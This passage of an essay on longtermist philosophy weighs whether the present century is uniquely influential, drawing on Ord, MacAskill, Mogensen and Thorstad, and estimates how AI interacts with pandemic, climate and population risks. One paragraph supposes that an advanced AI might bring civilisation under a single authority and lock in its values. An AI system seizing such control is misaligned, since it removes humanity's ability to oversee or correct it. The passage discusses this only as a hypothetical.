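Ord and MacAskill were partly answering different questions. Another commenter distinguished the first year anyone was called Steve from the year with the most Steves. The first Steve probably came early in the history of such names, but the peak could come at any time. Ord's rule suits extinction and lock-in, which are firsts, while MacAskill is asking about a peak. The two questions have similar answers only if a century that contains extinction or lock-in is also likely to be the most influential, which Ord finds plausible.

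Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, adds that MacAskill builds a vast future into the claim, which removes the danger that made Parfit think this period was critical. Without that assumption, the chance that ours is the most influential century left can be much higher. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that it is the first of 10,000 still to come. The chance that ours is the most influential of those that remain is then at least 10%, because it is certain to be if it is the last. Dividing 1 by the expected number of centuries, about 9,000, would greatly underestimate that chance.

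Mogensen also doubts the argument from trends. People in the past shaped our values, our wealth and the choices open to us, so calling them less influential than we are is odd. MacAskill can call them less influential only by counting much of what they passed on as investment, and he never clearly distinguishes investment from spending.

### Growth that cannot last

MacAskill thinks rapid growth is the best reason to consider the present unusual. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, every atom in the galaxy would have to support about 10¹⁹ times today's world output. So growth this fast can last for only a small part of any long future. While it lasts, people invent things quickly, so they are more likely to come across the invention that decides what happens later.

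He accepts that this makes the present era a strong candidate, but not that it makes this particular century one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls within the 10,000 years or so in which fast growth is possible. If that chance is spread evenly over those 100 centuries, ours has a 0.1% chance. Fast growth also makes it harder to influence the distant future, because long-term plans rarely survive rapid change.

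MacAskill has since come to see this century as much more important. In 2025 he and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less, and that people should start preparing for the decisions they would have to make as a result. He also estimates that events this century will resolve about a third of the uncertainty about the long-run future. At most three centuries can each resolve a third of it, so if he is right, this century must be among the most important there will ever be. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier scepticism, though he could still hold that later people will spend money more wisely.

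### Thorstad's doubts about a time of perils

Parfit, Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan believed that humanity is in a "time of perils", meaning that the risk of extinction is high now but will become very low if we survive the next few centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the case for preventing extinction depends on this belief far more than most people realise.

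He starts with a model in which every century is equally valuable and has the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20% and humanity survives this century, its expected future is worth five centuries, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, has a 2% chance of saving that future, so it is worth a tenth of a century. If the risk is 2%, the expected future is worth 50 centuries, but cutting this century's risk by a tenth has only a 0.2% chance of saving it, so the cut is again worth a tenth of a century. When the risk is higher, cutting it by a tenth is more likely to prevent extinction but saves a shorter expected future, and the two effects cancel exactly.

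The result changes if the danger is temporary. The next table shows the value of the same one-tenth cut in this century's risk, assuming a 20% risk in each dangerous century.

| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of surviving it | Value if later risk is 1% a century | Value if later risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6 centuries | 16 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 0.9 | 8.3 |
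| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 20 centuries | 1% | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Survival this century is enormously valuable only if the danger ends soon and almost completely. Thorstad sees little reason to expect that. People who think the risk is high attribute it to powerful new technology. Later technology will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise.

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser. Thorstad replies that they don't explain how wisdom could cut the risk by the huge factor they need. A world government, for example, would care about protecting everyone and not only one nation's citizens. But India and China each contain over 15% of the world's people, so it would have at most six or seven times as many people to protect as either does now.

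Leopold Aschenbrenner made an economic argument in 2020 that people should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety as they grow richer, because more consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils. But in Aschenbrenner's model consumption causes the risk, whereas AI and engineered germs are dangerous because of the technology itself. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could push one towards it. Each country would also prefer to let the others pay for everyone's safety.

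### AI as a common cause

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that an advanced AI system could end the perils by putting civilisation under a single authority able to control every other danger. If it could, AI would be both the largest risk on Ord's list and the most plausible way to remove the rest. That authority could also lock in whatever values it started with.

Less extreme forms of AI already affect the other candidates. When Ord wrote his book, biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted about 200 million. Ord thinks such rapid progress could create new dangers faster than people can respond to them, and that language models could help more people learn to make a dangerous pathogen. AI that could reliably find submarines would make a first strike more tempting.

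AI could worsen climate change or slow it, because faster growth would raise emissions while faster research could make clean energy cheaper. It could also prevent Jones's Empty Planet, since the supply of ideas would no longer depend on the number of people. Self-replicating robots could settle the solar system long before human colonists could alone.

Other candidate turning points can also affect AI. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so a war there could set AI back by years. A decline in the number of young workers would make automation more profitable, but it would also leave fewer researchers to develop it.

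Ranking turning points by cause doesn't account well for these links. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell to 0.4% if governments and companies then adopted strong safeguards.

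| Situation | Chance in a year | Chance over 25 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without such AI | 0.3% | 7% |
| With such AI | 1.5% | 31% |
| With such AI and strong safeguards | 0.4% | 10% |

AI adds about 24 percentage points to pandemic risk over 25 years, and safeguards remove most of that increase. Someone ranking the candidates could attribute the increase to AI or to pandemics, and the choice could change the ranking. Counting it under both would overstate the total. A fair measure of AI's importance would also subtract the disasters it prevents, which nobody can observe.

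Because the candidates affect one another, population decline and climate change are also less predictable than they look. The UN's population projections and the standard climate scenarios assume no nuclear war and no lasting shift in the rate of economic growth. If AI transforms the economy in the 2040s, both could be badly wrong by 2100. If AI progress stalls, the slow fall in population could matter more than anything AI companies did in the 2020s.
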